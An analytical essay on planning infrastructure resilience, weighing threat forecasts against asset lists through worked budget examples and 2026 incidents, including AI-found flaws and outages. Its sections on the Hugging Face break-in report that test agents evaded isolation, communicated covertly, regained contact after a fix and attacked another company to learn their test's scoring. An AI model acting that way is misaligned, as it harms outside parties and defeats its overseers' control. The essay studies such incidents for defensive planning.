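Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, described how a ranking of threats can become wrong because the attacker knows it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker knows the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work. He chooses the third, so the attacks the experts thought most likely have no chance of happening.

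Keeping the ranking secret does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, an attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of working, or plan B, which has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can either cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000 or cut the deaths from each plan to 200,000. Suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. Four times in ten he learns that it won't, and switches to A. Defending lightly against both plans then saves 576,000 lives on average, while defending only against B saves 540,000, even though B is twice as likely to work. A defender who ranks the plans by their chance of working can choose wrongly even if his estimates are accurate, because the ranking leaves out what the attacker can learn before striking.

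Brown and Cox recommend considering every set of probabilities that fits what the defender knows, then choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss across those sets. They also recommend that the US Department of Homeland Security calculate where spending would most improve resilience, instead of asking experts where risk is highest.

Defending one place pushes attacks towards others. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) models a defender who spreads money over several sites and an attacker who sees the result and strikes one of them. If the defender protects a minor site too well, the attacker may turn to one that matters more. If a technology made buildings invulnerable but cost so much that only towers of more than 100 storeys had it, terrorists could attack towers of 99 storeys, and society would be hardly any safer. It can also be right to leave some sites undefended,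 which is why Bier criticised a federal rule that guaranteed every state 0.75% of certain preparedness grants.

Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, worked out how a defender should divide a limited budget. He began with sites that don't affect each other, then added spending that protects all of them, such as intelligence or border defence. He also considered dangers that are partly natural, such as disease, and a defender who is unsure which targets the attacker prefers.

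In the simplest case, the defender makes the attacker's most tempting target as unattractive as the budget allows. She spends on that site until it is no more tempting than the next one, then protects both until they match a third, and so on until the money runs out. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, proved that the defender always has one best plan and doesn't need to randomise. Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott (2025), in *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games*, derived formulas for how often to protect each site when the defender does randomise.

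Powell's defender needs to know what the attacker would gain at each site, but she doesn't need to forecast where the attack will come. An asset-centric planner asks a similar question, which is how much harm each loss would do. The answers can differ, since a terrorist may value the Statue of Liberty far more than an economist would.

### Three assets and a budget of three

Suppose a regional government has 3 units of money to protect a power station, a waterworks and a payments centre. If they failed undefended, the losses would be 100, 60 and 40 respectively. Spending x on an asset cuts its loss from V to V·e^(−x). One unit leaves 37% of the loss, two leave 14% and three leave 5%, so each extra unit prevents less loss than the one before.

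The threat planner forecasts that an attack, if it comes, has a probability of 0.1 of hitting the power station, 0.8 of hitting the waterworks and 0.1 of hitting the payments centre. Multiplying these by the assets' values gives expected losses of 10, 48 and 4. With this loss curve, the next bit of money always reduces expected loss most where the remaining expected loss is largest, so she spends only on the waterworks until its expected loss has fallen to 10, which takes 1.57 units. She splits the remaining 1.43 equally between the waterworks and the power station, which brings each of them down to 4.9. The payments centre gets nothing because its expected loss was only 4 to begin with.

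Her colleague has no forecast. He assumes that an attacker would value the three assets as he does, and follows Powell's procedure. He spends 0.51 on the power station to bring it down to 60, then 0.41 each on the power station and the waterworks to bring both down to 40. He splits the remaining 1.68 equally among the three assets.

| Plan | Power station | Waterworks | Payments centre | Expected loss if the forecast holds | Worst loss |
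|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat plan | 0.72 | 2.28 | 0 | 13.8 | 48.9 |
| Asset plan | 1.48 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| Compromise | 1.16 | 1.61 | 0.24 | 15.9 | 31.5 |

The threat plan does much better than the asset plan if the forecast holds. But if an attacker studies the defences and strikes the power station, the region loses 48.9. Spending 0.2 on the waterworks would have been enough to make it no more tempting than the power station, so the planner's other 2.1 units achieved nothing against this attacker.

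If the forecast is right with probability q and a wrong forecast means the worst possible strike, the threat plan loses 13.8q + 48.9(1 − q) on average. This is less than the asset plan's 22.9 only if q is above about 74%. It is hard to predict people's actions that reliably. Brown and Cox cite research finding that experts' probabilities for the actions of foreign governments, combatants and political leaders tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses.

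A planner should be readier to act on an uncertain forecast of accidents than on an equally uncertain forecast of attacks, because a drifting AI model does not look for the weakest defence. If all three assets are equally likely to fail when the forecast is wrong, the threat plan loses 31.7 on average in those cases, and it beats the asset plan once the forecast is right about half the time. But the asset plan is the best possible plan when all three assets are equally likely to fail, so a planner with no idea about the cause has a good reason to choose it even if no enemy is involved.

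The compromise plan in the last row gives the forecast half weight. It averages the forecast's probabilities with equal probabilities for each asset, which gives about 0.22, 0.57 and 0.22, and then divides the budget by the same method as the threat plan. If the forecast holds, the loss is only 2.2 higher than under the threat plan. The worst loss is 17 lower. Assuming a wrong forecast means the worst strike, the compromise is the best of the three plans if the forecast is right between about 55% and 89% of the time.

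### The asset that nobody listed

Now suppose that every hospital in the region relies on one AI service to schedule its operations. The service's failure would cause a loss of 80, more than the loss of the waterworks, but nobody has listed it. All three plans leave it unprotected, and if it fails, the region loses 80 however carefully the planners divided their 3 units.

The asset planner could move 1 unit to general recovery, such as a repair crew with spare equipment and regular practice. A capabilities-based planner would recognise this part of the plan, because it cuts every loss by the same fraction whether or not anyone listed the asset. The move leaves only 2 units for the three listed assets, so their losses rise from 22.9 to 31.9 before counting recovery. If recovery cuts losses by more than about 28%, the move reduces losses even on the listed assets alone, since 72% of 31.9 is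 22.9.

If recovery cuts losses by 40%, the worst listed loss is 19.1 and the unlisted loss, from the hospital service, falls from 80 to 48. The planner is then better off whether or not the blow hits something he had listed. If recovery cuts losses by only 20%, each listed loss is 25.5, slightly worse than before, while the hospital loss falls to 64. That trade is worth making if at least one blow in seven would hit something he had not listed.

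The threat planner could also gain from moving a unit, but if her forecast holds, she would need a cut of about 32% to do so.

Finding the missing asset would help the hospitals more. If the planner had listed the scheduling service, he could have spread his 3 units over four assets and cut every loss to 31.3. With 1 unit in recovery, at 40%, the worst loss would be about 24. This is a strong reason to trace suppliers, tedious as that is. But he can't be sure a search will find every dependency, and the recovery crew would also help with the next asset he missed.

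The US government has shifted its cyber security strategy from prevention towards resilience in recent years, and in June 2026 CISA's acting chief called major disruptions to infrastructure inevitable (Geller, 2026, *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*).

The National Research Council suggested when each approach should lead. For short-term decisions, planners can use intelligence about an enemy's intentions with some confidence. For investments that will last many years, the council preferred planning to recover from many kinds of disruption, whether caused by terrorists, storms or industrial accidents. This seems right for AI too. A warning that criminals are exploiting a flaw this week deserves an immediate response, but it does little to predict which AI failure a control room built this year will face in 2035.

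### What the arithmetic leaves out

The example assumes that only one asset is hit. Bier made the same assumption, and concluded that a small town's water system may be fairly safe because there are so many others to attack. But the Minnesota hackers hit dozens of systems at once, and a fault in a shared AI model could spread as widely. If one fault hit all three listed assets, the total loss would be 95 under the threat plan, 69 under the asset plan and 57 under the asset plan with 40% recovery. The 57 is optimistic, because it assumes one crew can work in three places at once.

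The 40% figure is invented, and a real one would be hard to measure before an emergency. Recovery also can't start until somebody notices the failure. Some harms, such as deaths or a rival copying stolen model weights, can't be undone, so a planner has to prevent them.

The attacker in the example also puts the same effort into his attack however well the target is defended. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, showed that more defence may make an attacker give up, because the attack is less worthwhile, or try harder to compensate. They offered their model for qualitative insight and did not expect officials to base specific decisions on it, because its inputs are often hard to estimate. The same caution applies to the 74% and the 28%. They are useful for comparing plans and seeing which assumptions matter, but an official who put them in a budget document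 would repeat the mistake made with the Chicago scores.

Some protections also work only if they are fully funded. A town can't buy a third of a water tank, and half a trained crew may be no use at night.

Finally, the example has one planner with one budget, whereas many separate companies own most infrastructure. Bier found that separate owners may spend too much in total, because each gains by pushing the attacker towards its neighbours. In computer security, owners often spend too little and rely on others, because a company that keeps a virus out also protects everyone it might have infected. Owners would probably also spend too little on protection against an AI agent that spreads from one network to another, which is a reason for a government to pay for some of that protection.

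### CISA's hundred companies

CISA had to make a similar choice in 2026 because it had too few staff to advise every operator. *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026) describes how a working group from across the government identified companies whose functions matter most to the economy, public health and safety, national security and defence. This step was asset-centric, similar to the National Critical Functions.

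CISA then compared the result with five to six years of intelligence about what foreign hackers seemed to value, based on where they had gained a foothold and where they were spending their research budgets. About 100 companies appeared on both lists. CISA is talking to these companies first about hardening their systems, and many of the talks have included assessments under CI Fortify, its programme for operating while cut off from outside networks.

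Planners have good reason to divide a budget between likely threats and vital assets. Bier called it hopeless to defend a large number of separate assets one by one, and thought good intelligence about attackers helps a defender concentrate on the few that matter. CISA also looks beyond the companies on its list. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, said that if a port is important, CISA also needs to speak to the port's energy and telecoms providers.

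The difficulty is the rule that a company must be on both lists. The companies in this table are invented:

| Company | Provides a vital function? | Do adversaries value it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large port where foreign hackers have a foothold | Yes | Yes | Talks |
| The supplier of an AI model that sets chemical doses at hundreds of waterworks | Yes | No sign of it | Left out |
| A games company whose customer records hackers want | No | Yes | Left out |

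Leaving out the games company would do the country little harm, but leaving out the dosing supplier could be serious, and CISA would be doing so only because no hostile government had shown an interest in it. Intelligence on adversaries can't reveal a danger that involves no adversary, so the second list omits exactly the companies where an accident would be the main worry.

Old intelligence is also a weak guide to new attacks. Going back five or six years from November 2026 takes the record to 2020 or 2021, before ChatGPT appeared. What hackers wanted then may not show where they will strike once they can use AI agents, or once their targets depend on such agents. If a new cause of harm is unrelated to what adversaries used to value, choosing by old intelligence is no better than choosing at random among the vital companies. For example, if the working group had named 400 vital companies,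 such a cause would hit one outside the chosen 100 three times out of four.

Funding only assets that are both vital and likely targets can be a poor choice even when the intelligence is right. In the regional example, only the waterworks would qualify, so it would get all 3 units. Its loss would fall to 3, while the power station's would stay at 100. If the forecast held, the expected loss would be 16.4, compared with 13.8 for the threat plan, which spent something on the power station. FEMA's weights avoided this problem because a low threat score reduced a place's total score without ruling it out.

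The comparison is a little unfair to CISA, since the 100 companies are only its first round of talks and Andersen wants to learn from them what works. But CISA could reduce the risk with a small change, by reserving, say, 20 of the 100 places for the companies whose failure would do the most harm, regardless of the intelligence. It might then talk to the dosing supplier.

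## Checking both methods against AI incidents and slow harms

CISA will not learn whether it chose the right hundred companies until something fails. Four events of 2026 offer an earlier, rougher test of the ideas behind such choices: a break-in by AI agents, a week of outages, drone strikes on data centres, and the withdrawal of a proposed security standard. For each event, a planner can ask whether the cause was on a list, whether the target was on one, what a threat plan and an asset plan would have had ready, and what the outcome showed.

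### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. This is an inference, and the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and sorted more than a thousand long transcripts using AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable.

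Several threat lists already included the cause in outline, but they were wrong about who would direct the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack as matching an "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of incidents with misbehaving agents across the major AI companies. OpenAI's technical report, quoted in CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, concludes that organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction.

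OpenAI's threat list also helped create the danger. The list included hacking ability, so the company tested its models for it, with weaker safeguards than its products have, to see what the models could do. It later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's ordinary settings.

The target is harder to place. Hugging Face would probably fall under information technology in the American scheme, but CISA's list of assets is classified. A bigger difficulty is that OpenAI was best able to prevent the harm, but the target belonged to someone else. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the events did not affect its customers' data or the working of its products. If OpenAI had planned only to keep its own services running, it would have found nothing wrong in July. It needed something like the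 British rule that counts certain chemical and nuclear sites as critical because of the harm they could do to people nearby.

Hugging Face responded well using defences that don't depend on the cause of an attack. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models. It announced this on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. But rebuilding the machines could not undo the agents' copying of private data.

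Hugging Face also found a gap in its preparations when it tried to use AI to analyse the attack. The commercial models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff switched to an open-weight model on the company's own computers, and the company now advises others to have one vetted and ready. Few planners would have found this gap by listing either attackers or assets, though a realistic exercise might have exposed it.

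### The outages of November

Several larger organisations had failures in November 2026 with no known attacker. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) collected the explanations in an Associated Press report, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email and workplace tools, worldwide | A failed server upgrade and a hidden defect in a network fix begun in the summer |
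| 13 November | The Federal Aviation Administration's network, which grounded flights across the US for over four hours | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store, music and support services | An internal update |
| 17 November | A National Security Agency (NSA) network for classified messages | Trouble during scheduled maintenance |

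Officials and politicians disagreed about whether AI connected the incidents. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that they were unrelated. *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) reports that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees saw a common pressure behind them, the rush to patch flaws found by AI. It also reports that the governor of the Bank of England expects this rush to cause outages in finance too.

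The evidence for this is good in one case and thin in the others. Clayton himself blamed the NSA outage on patches that followed an October alert about flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI had helped find those flaws. Microsoft denied that AI or agents caused its outage, but it has not disclosed what its summer fix was meant to repair, so the question remains open. Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, blames decades of neglected maintenance and underinvestment. Both accounts could be right, because old systems are more likely to break when people change them more often.

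Both kinds of list covered this case, but the aviation network still had no working backup. Britain had put "digital resilience failure" on its risk register in July, and air travel and payments belong to sectors that the US has long called critical.

The NSA outage also shows how a defence against one threat can cause another failure. Even so, a single organisation is usually better off acting quickly. Suppose that installing a patch at once carries a 1% chance of a four-hour outage. Testing it for a week first cuts that chance to 0.2%, but leaves a 3% chance that hackers get in and shut the network for three days. The expected outage is 0.04 hours if the organisation patches at once and about 2.2 hours if it waits.

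A faulty patch does more harm when a thousand organisations install it on the same afternoon, because their customers then can't switch to an unaffected provider. Each organisation could patch a tenth of its machines, watch them for an hour and then patch the rest. This would sacrifice very little protection and catch faults that appear quickly, though not a defect like Microsoft's, which stayed hidden for months.

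Starks (2026), in *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*, quotes CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, as saying that "people just care about the outcomes", such as clean water and full grocery shelves. Andersen thought that talk of AI-found flaws had perhaps made people forget about building and testing for resilience. Focusing on outcomes is a sound rule for restoring a service but is less useful for preventing the next outage. If hurried patching is a common cause, the remedy is staged patching, which nobody would adopt without asking about the cause.

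The grounding of flights shows that much also depends on how a function is worded. If the function is "aircraft keep flying", the system failed for four hours, but if it is "aircraft do not collide", the plan worked properly by stopping departures when communications failed.

### Drones over the cloud

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed near a third site, in Bahrain, damaged it. A utility running its dosing model in one of these data centres could have lost the model.

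Amazon had prepared for the loss of a building by dividing each region into at least three separate zones, so that the others could take over if one failed. But the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The article cites the Uptime Institute's view that this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size. Kahn (2026) reported outages in banking and payments. The AP described the disruption as local and limited, unlike the worldwide outages that software faults at Amazon have caused.

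The zones in a region are all within 100 km of one another. This distance protects against a fire or a burst pipe, but one attacker can easily reach all of them. Suppose each zone has an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that at least two of three fail in the same year is about 0.03%, or one in 3,400, and even then the two failures would have to overlap. If there is also a 1% chance that somebody attacks the whole region, the risk is more than 30 times higher, and the third zone adds almost no protection. A planner who protects an asset with spare copies still has to assume how far a cause of failure can reach when deciding where to put them.

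The physical security was more openly threat-centric. Guards, fences and cameras were meant to keep intruders out and did nothing against drones. Bob Kolasky, the former CISA official, offers a reason such plans fall behind. He argues in HSToday's *From Code to Concrete* that the biggest shifts in risk often come from changes in the infrastructure, not from new threats. Iran had owned drones for years, but more banks, governments and AI services had come to depend on a few large buildings within their range.

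Amazon advised its customers to move their work to other regions. Customers that had practised this could do it whatever the cause of the outage, so it is a good example of a general capability. But a bank whose regulator requires it to keep its records in the country has no distant region to move them to.

### A standard that failed in time

Computers use digital signatures to check that a message or software update came from its supposed sender. A powerful enough quantum computer could break most of the signature schemes in use today, so in 2022 NIST invited designs for new ones. One design, HAWK, passed two rounds of expert review and was among the nine candidates left in May 2026.

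Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for about $100,000. On a small version that the designers had published as a challenge, the attack cut the work of finding the secret key from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a reduction of some 67 million times. The full-size versions remained impractical to break. Doubling the key size would have restored the lost strength, but HAWK's designers judged that this would make it uncompetitive and withdrew it on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2026).

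The cause was literally on the list, because NIST runs a public competition so that people can find flaws before anyone relies on the winner. Researchers had even worked out that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would make an attack possible, but they had not found a usable one.

The target was on no list of assets because nobody had deployed the scheme, and it might have been left off even after deployment. A waterworks that traced its dependencies would list the pump controller and the company that sells it. Few would also list the mathematics the controller uses to verify updates, and no supplier owns that mathematics, so there is none to ask about it. Yet a flaw in a widely used scheme would weaken plants, banks and hospitals on the same day.

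An asset planner could still prepare by making sure every system can change its signature scheme quickly, and by keeping a second scheme built on different mathematics. HAWK doesn't show how well this works, because nobody had to replace it. It does support public review, although experts missed in two years what an AI model found in under three days. Anthropic warns that many ciphers now in use have received less scrutiny than they deserve and may contain weaknesses. Reviewing those ciphers now would be too late to avoid the expense of replacing any that prove weak.

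### The answers together, and the trouble with hindsight

| Case | Cause on a list? | Target on a list? | Threat plan would have ready | Asset plan would have ready | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents attack Hugging Face | Yes, but with a human in charge | Unclear, and outside OpenAI's own services | Monitoring of agents, and rules for stopping a test | Clean rebuilds and new credentials | Recovery began before anyone knew the cause, but copied data stayed copied |
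| November outages | Yes, as failed updates | Yes | Fast patching, which probably caused one of them | A backup service | Services came back, some after hours |
| Strikes on Amazon | Broadly, but not in the buildings' security | Data centres in the UK, and cloud companies within a US sector | Air defence, or sites out of range | Copies in other zones and regions | Nearby copies failed together |
| HAWK | Yes, as undiscovered flaws | No | Public review before use | A quick change of scheme | Review worked, and nobody tested the change |

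The second column looks too positive. Most of its answers depend on how broadly the threat is described. Every list before July 2026 included "a cyber attack", but probably none included "a group of test agents, with nobody directing them, attacks another company to find out how their test is scored". Anyone who knows how an incident turned out can word the threat so that the list seems to have either predicted it or missed it.

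In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed how strong this effect is. He gave people an account of an obscure historical conflict and told some of them how it had ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when it was false. Being told an ending also changed which facts in the account they thought had mattered.

It would be easy to make the same mistake about OpenAI's warning signs. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the test need not stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Whether that decision was as careless as it now looks depends on figures such as how often these alerts come before a serious break-in and how much it costs to stop a test. We can't learn those figures from the fact that this alert turned out to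 matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one such alert in a thousand comes before a serious break-in and that stopping a test costs $100,000. A company that stopped every time would spend $100 million for each break-in it prevented.

A fairer criticism relies only on what the company already knew. In late May, a different team had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet, but the people who handled the later incident did not realise that this had happened or what it meant. The company could have connected the two reports without hindsight.

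The choice of cases also distorts the comparison. All four made the news, three of them because something had gone wrong. A filter that stopped an attack, or a backup that took over so smoothly that no customer noticed, would not have been included. That probably makes both kinds of plan look worse than they are. A planner who wanted better evidence would write down the expected causes, targets and recovery times before anything happened, keep the dated record, and count near misses along with disasters.

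### Harms that interrupt nothing

In each of these cases something stopped, leaked or had to be withdrawn. AI can also do harm while every system works as its owner intended.

Eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and that it assisted suicides or failed to discourage them. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company points to the protections it has built for young users.

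Suppose, for planning purposes, that they are true. A threat planner might well have listed the cause, since it is easy to imagine the danger of a chatbot that agrees with a disturbed person. But that danger would not have met OpenAI's severity and novelty conditions for a tracked threat. The asset planner does worse, because an inventory of infrastructure does not list people, and ChatGPT was working throughout.

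The harm is also scattered, so it is easy to underrate. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. Most of them might have been in danger without ChatGPT, and some may have got help from it, so the figure is not a count of people it harmed. Still, a small change in how the model answers could affect more people than the loss of a large treatment plant, and there would be no single place where a state official would see an emergency.

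The usual signs of a healthy service, such as few outages or complaints, can even suggest that a service has improved when it has become worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the incident, explains that the update did well in standard tests and that users in the trial seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

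Loss of trust in information is even harder to tie to an asset. If people come to expect forgeries, a politician can dismiss a true report as fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested this in five survey experiments about real scandals, with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who claimed misinformation kept more support when the evidence was a written report, but the tactic largely failed against video. It also did not reduce people's general trust in the media. The damage found was therefore narrower than many people fear. But the experiments took place before convincing AI video was common, and video evidence may soon be easier to dismiss.

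Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) take the idea furthest in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that people could lose most of their influence over society without any takeover or breakdown. They reason that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately control them, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions have needed people to work, pay taxes, serve as soldiers, and make and pass on culture.

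As AI becomes able to do this work more cheaply, each company or ministry has a reason to use it, and one that holds back risks falling behind its rivals. Each substitution does little harm by itself, but together they remove the need for people, and with it much of the pressure to consider what people want. The losses can also reinforce one another. Companies that earn their money through AI can use that money to shape the law, and a state that raises its revenue from those companies has less to fear from its citizens.

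The argument's weak point is the inference that people will have less influence once they are less needed. Retired people do little paid work, but politicians still court them because they vote. If votes are enough, people could stop working and keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in a society of workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that nobody has seen how much influence votes give people when hardly any voter is needed for anything. That reply seems fair, but it shows only that people might lose influence, not that they probably will.

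Neither method gives a planner a way to start on a slow harm like this. A planner who starts from threats can find no attacker and no event with a date. One who starts from assets finds water, payments and hospitals all working, quite possibly better than before.

### Putting democracy on the list

If trust, mental health or public influence must not fail, an asset planner can respond by adding them to the list beside the pumps. The United States tried something close to this with elections.

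On 6 January 2017, two weeks before leaving office, Barack Obama's homeland security secretary, Jeh Johnson, designated election infrastructure as critical infrastructure, making it a subsector of government facilities. It covers polling places, storage sites, vote-counting sites, voter registration databases, voting machines and the systems that report results. The designation came after Russian interference in the 2016 election, so the government listed election infrastructure as critical only after someone had attacked it.

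It did bring practical help. Election offices could ask the department for priority assistance, and within a year federal, state and local officials had a council to coordinate their work. Kolasky served on its executive committee. A small county's election office would have struggled to arrange this help for itself.

But the list contained the parts of an election that people can inspect. On the day of the designation, American intelligence agencies reported that Russia's aims had included undermining public faith in the democratic process. They also reported that the systems Russia had probed were not involved in counting votes. Russia had worked mainly through stolen emails, propaganda and social media. Secure voting machines support public faith by letting officials prove that the count was right, but that does little for voters who no longer believe officials.

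Widening a list also has drawbacks, including the extra demand on officials' attention. Designation affects how departments ration their limited resources, as CyberScoop noted in its report on the proposed AI sector, and the cloud computing industry has asked for designation too. If CISA's talks with operators each take a week of one team's time, adding fifty names to a list of a hundred means that the last company waits 50% longer.

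Designation also creates political problems. Many state officials opposed the 2017 designation because they run elections and feared that Washington would take over, and Johnson had to promise that it would not. Protecting trust in information is politically harder, because a government can guard a voter database without taking a side but has to decide which beliefs are sound in order to protect them. CISA's later efforts against false claims about elections drew accusations of censorship, and in February 2025 the agency put staff who had done such work on leave.

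The most promising entries are therefore probably functions that somebody can test. "Public influence" is too vague to protect. A town could instead list "the council can overturn any decision that an AI system makes about water charges, within 30 days" and check it once a year by overturning one. If the council found that nobody on the staff could work out a charge without the system, it would have discovered a loss of influence early enough to act. This is an impact tolerance like a bank's, but for influence instead of payments. The approach would take staff time every year and would cover only the losses the town had thought of.

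The harms in the OpenAI suits may not need a new entry. Product testing, medical oversight and the courts already deal with products that hurt people one at a time. They start with the injured person and count an injury even if no service has stopped.

### When the AI is inside the thing being protected

Keeping a service going becomes dangerous when the AI that does the harm is part of the service.

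OpenAI had a small version of the problem before the break-in. On 4 July an internal software service failed under heavy activity from the agents. Staff treated it as a security incident. They closed a route that the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the agents' messages to one another. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate. The company writes that it had not yet understood the wider implications. Despite the security fixes, staff restored the conditions for the attack when they restored the service.

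Backups are also less useful when the fault lies in the model itself. After an ordinary intrusion, engineers restore a clean copy from before the intruder arrived. But OpenAI found that training had probably reinforced some of the behaviour behind the July attack. A fault learned in training is present in every copy of the finished model, including any running in a second data centre. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible.

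A continuity plan therefore needs a way to deliver the service without the model, and a rule for when to use it. US agencies took a step in this direction in October with voluntary guidance that asks developers to write shutdown policies and to have executives, once they know the risks, take part in decisions to pause or restart (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). OpenAI has promised to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and to pause work automatically if nobody resolves it. Both are threat-centric measures added after the event, but an automatic pause doesn't require anybody to understand what is wrong, so it is useful against causes not yet listed.

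Pausing a service that people rely on can hurt them, while pausing a research test mostly causes delay. Suppose a hospital group uses an AI system to decide how urgently each of 1,000 patients a day needs to be seen, and after an update it makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 100. Without it, staff can safely assess only 700 patients, and one in 50 of the 300 who have to wait comes to serious harm. The hospital should switch the system off, because that harms six people a day instead of ten.

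If the hospital had cut its staff until they could assess only 400 patients, 600 would wait and 12 would come to harm. The hospital would then do better to leave running a system it knows to be dangerous. With these figures, switching the system off would do more harm than the fault once staff could assess fewer than 500 patients. Nothing would fail on the day staffing fell below that level, and the off switch would still be there.
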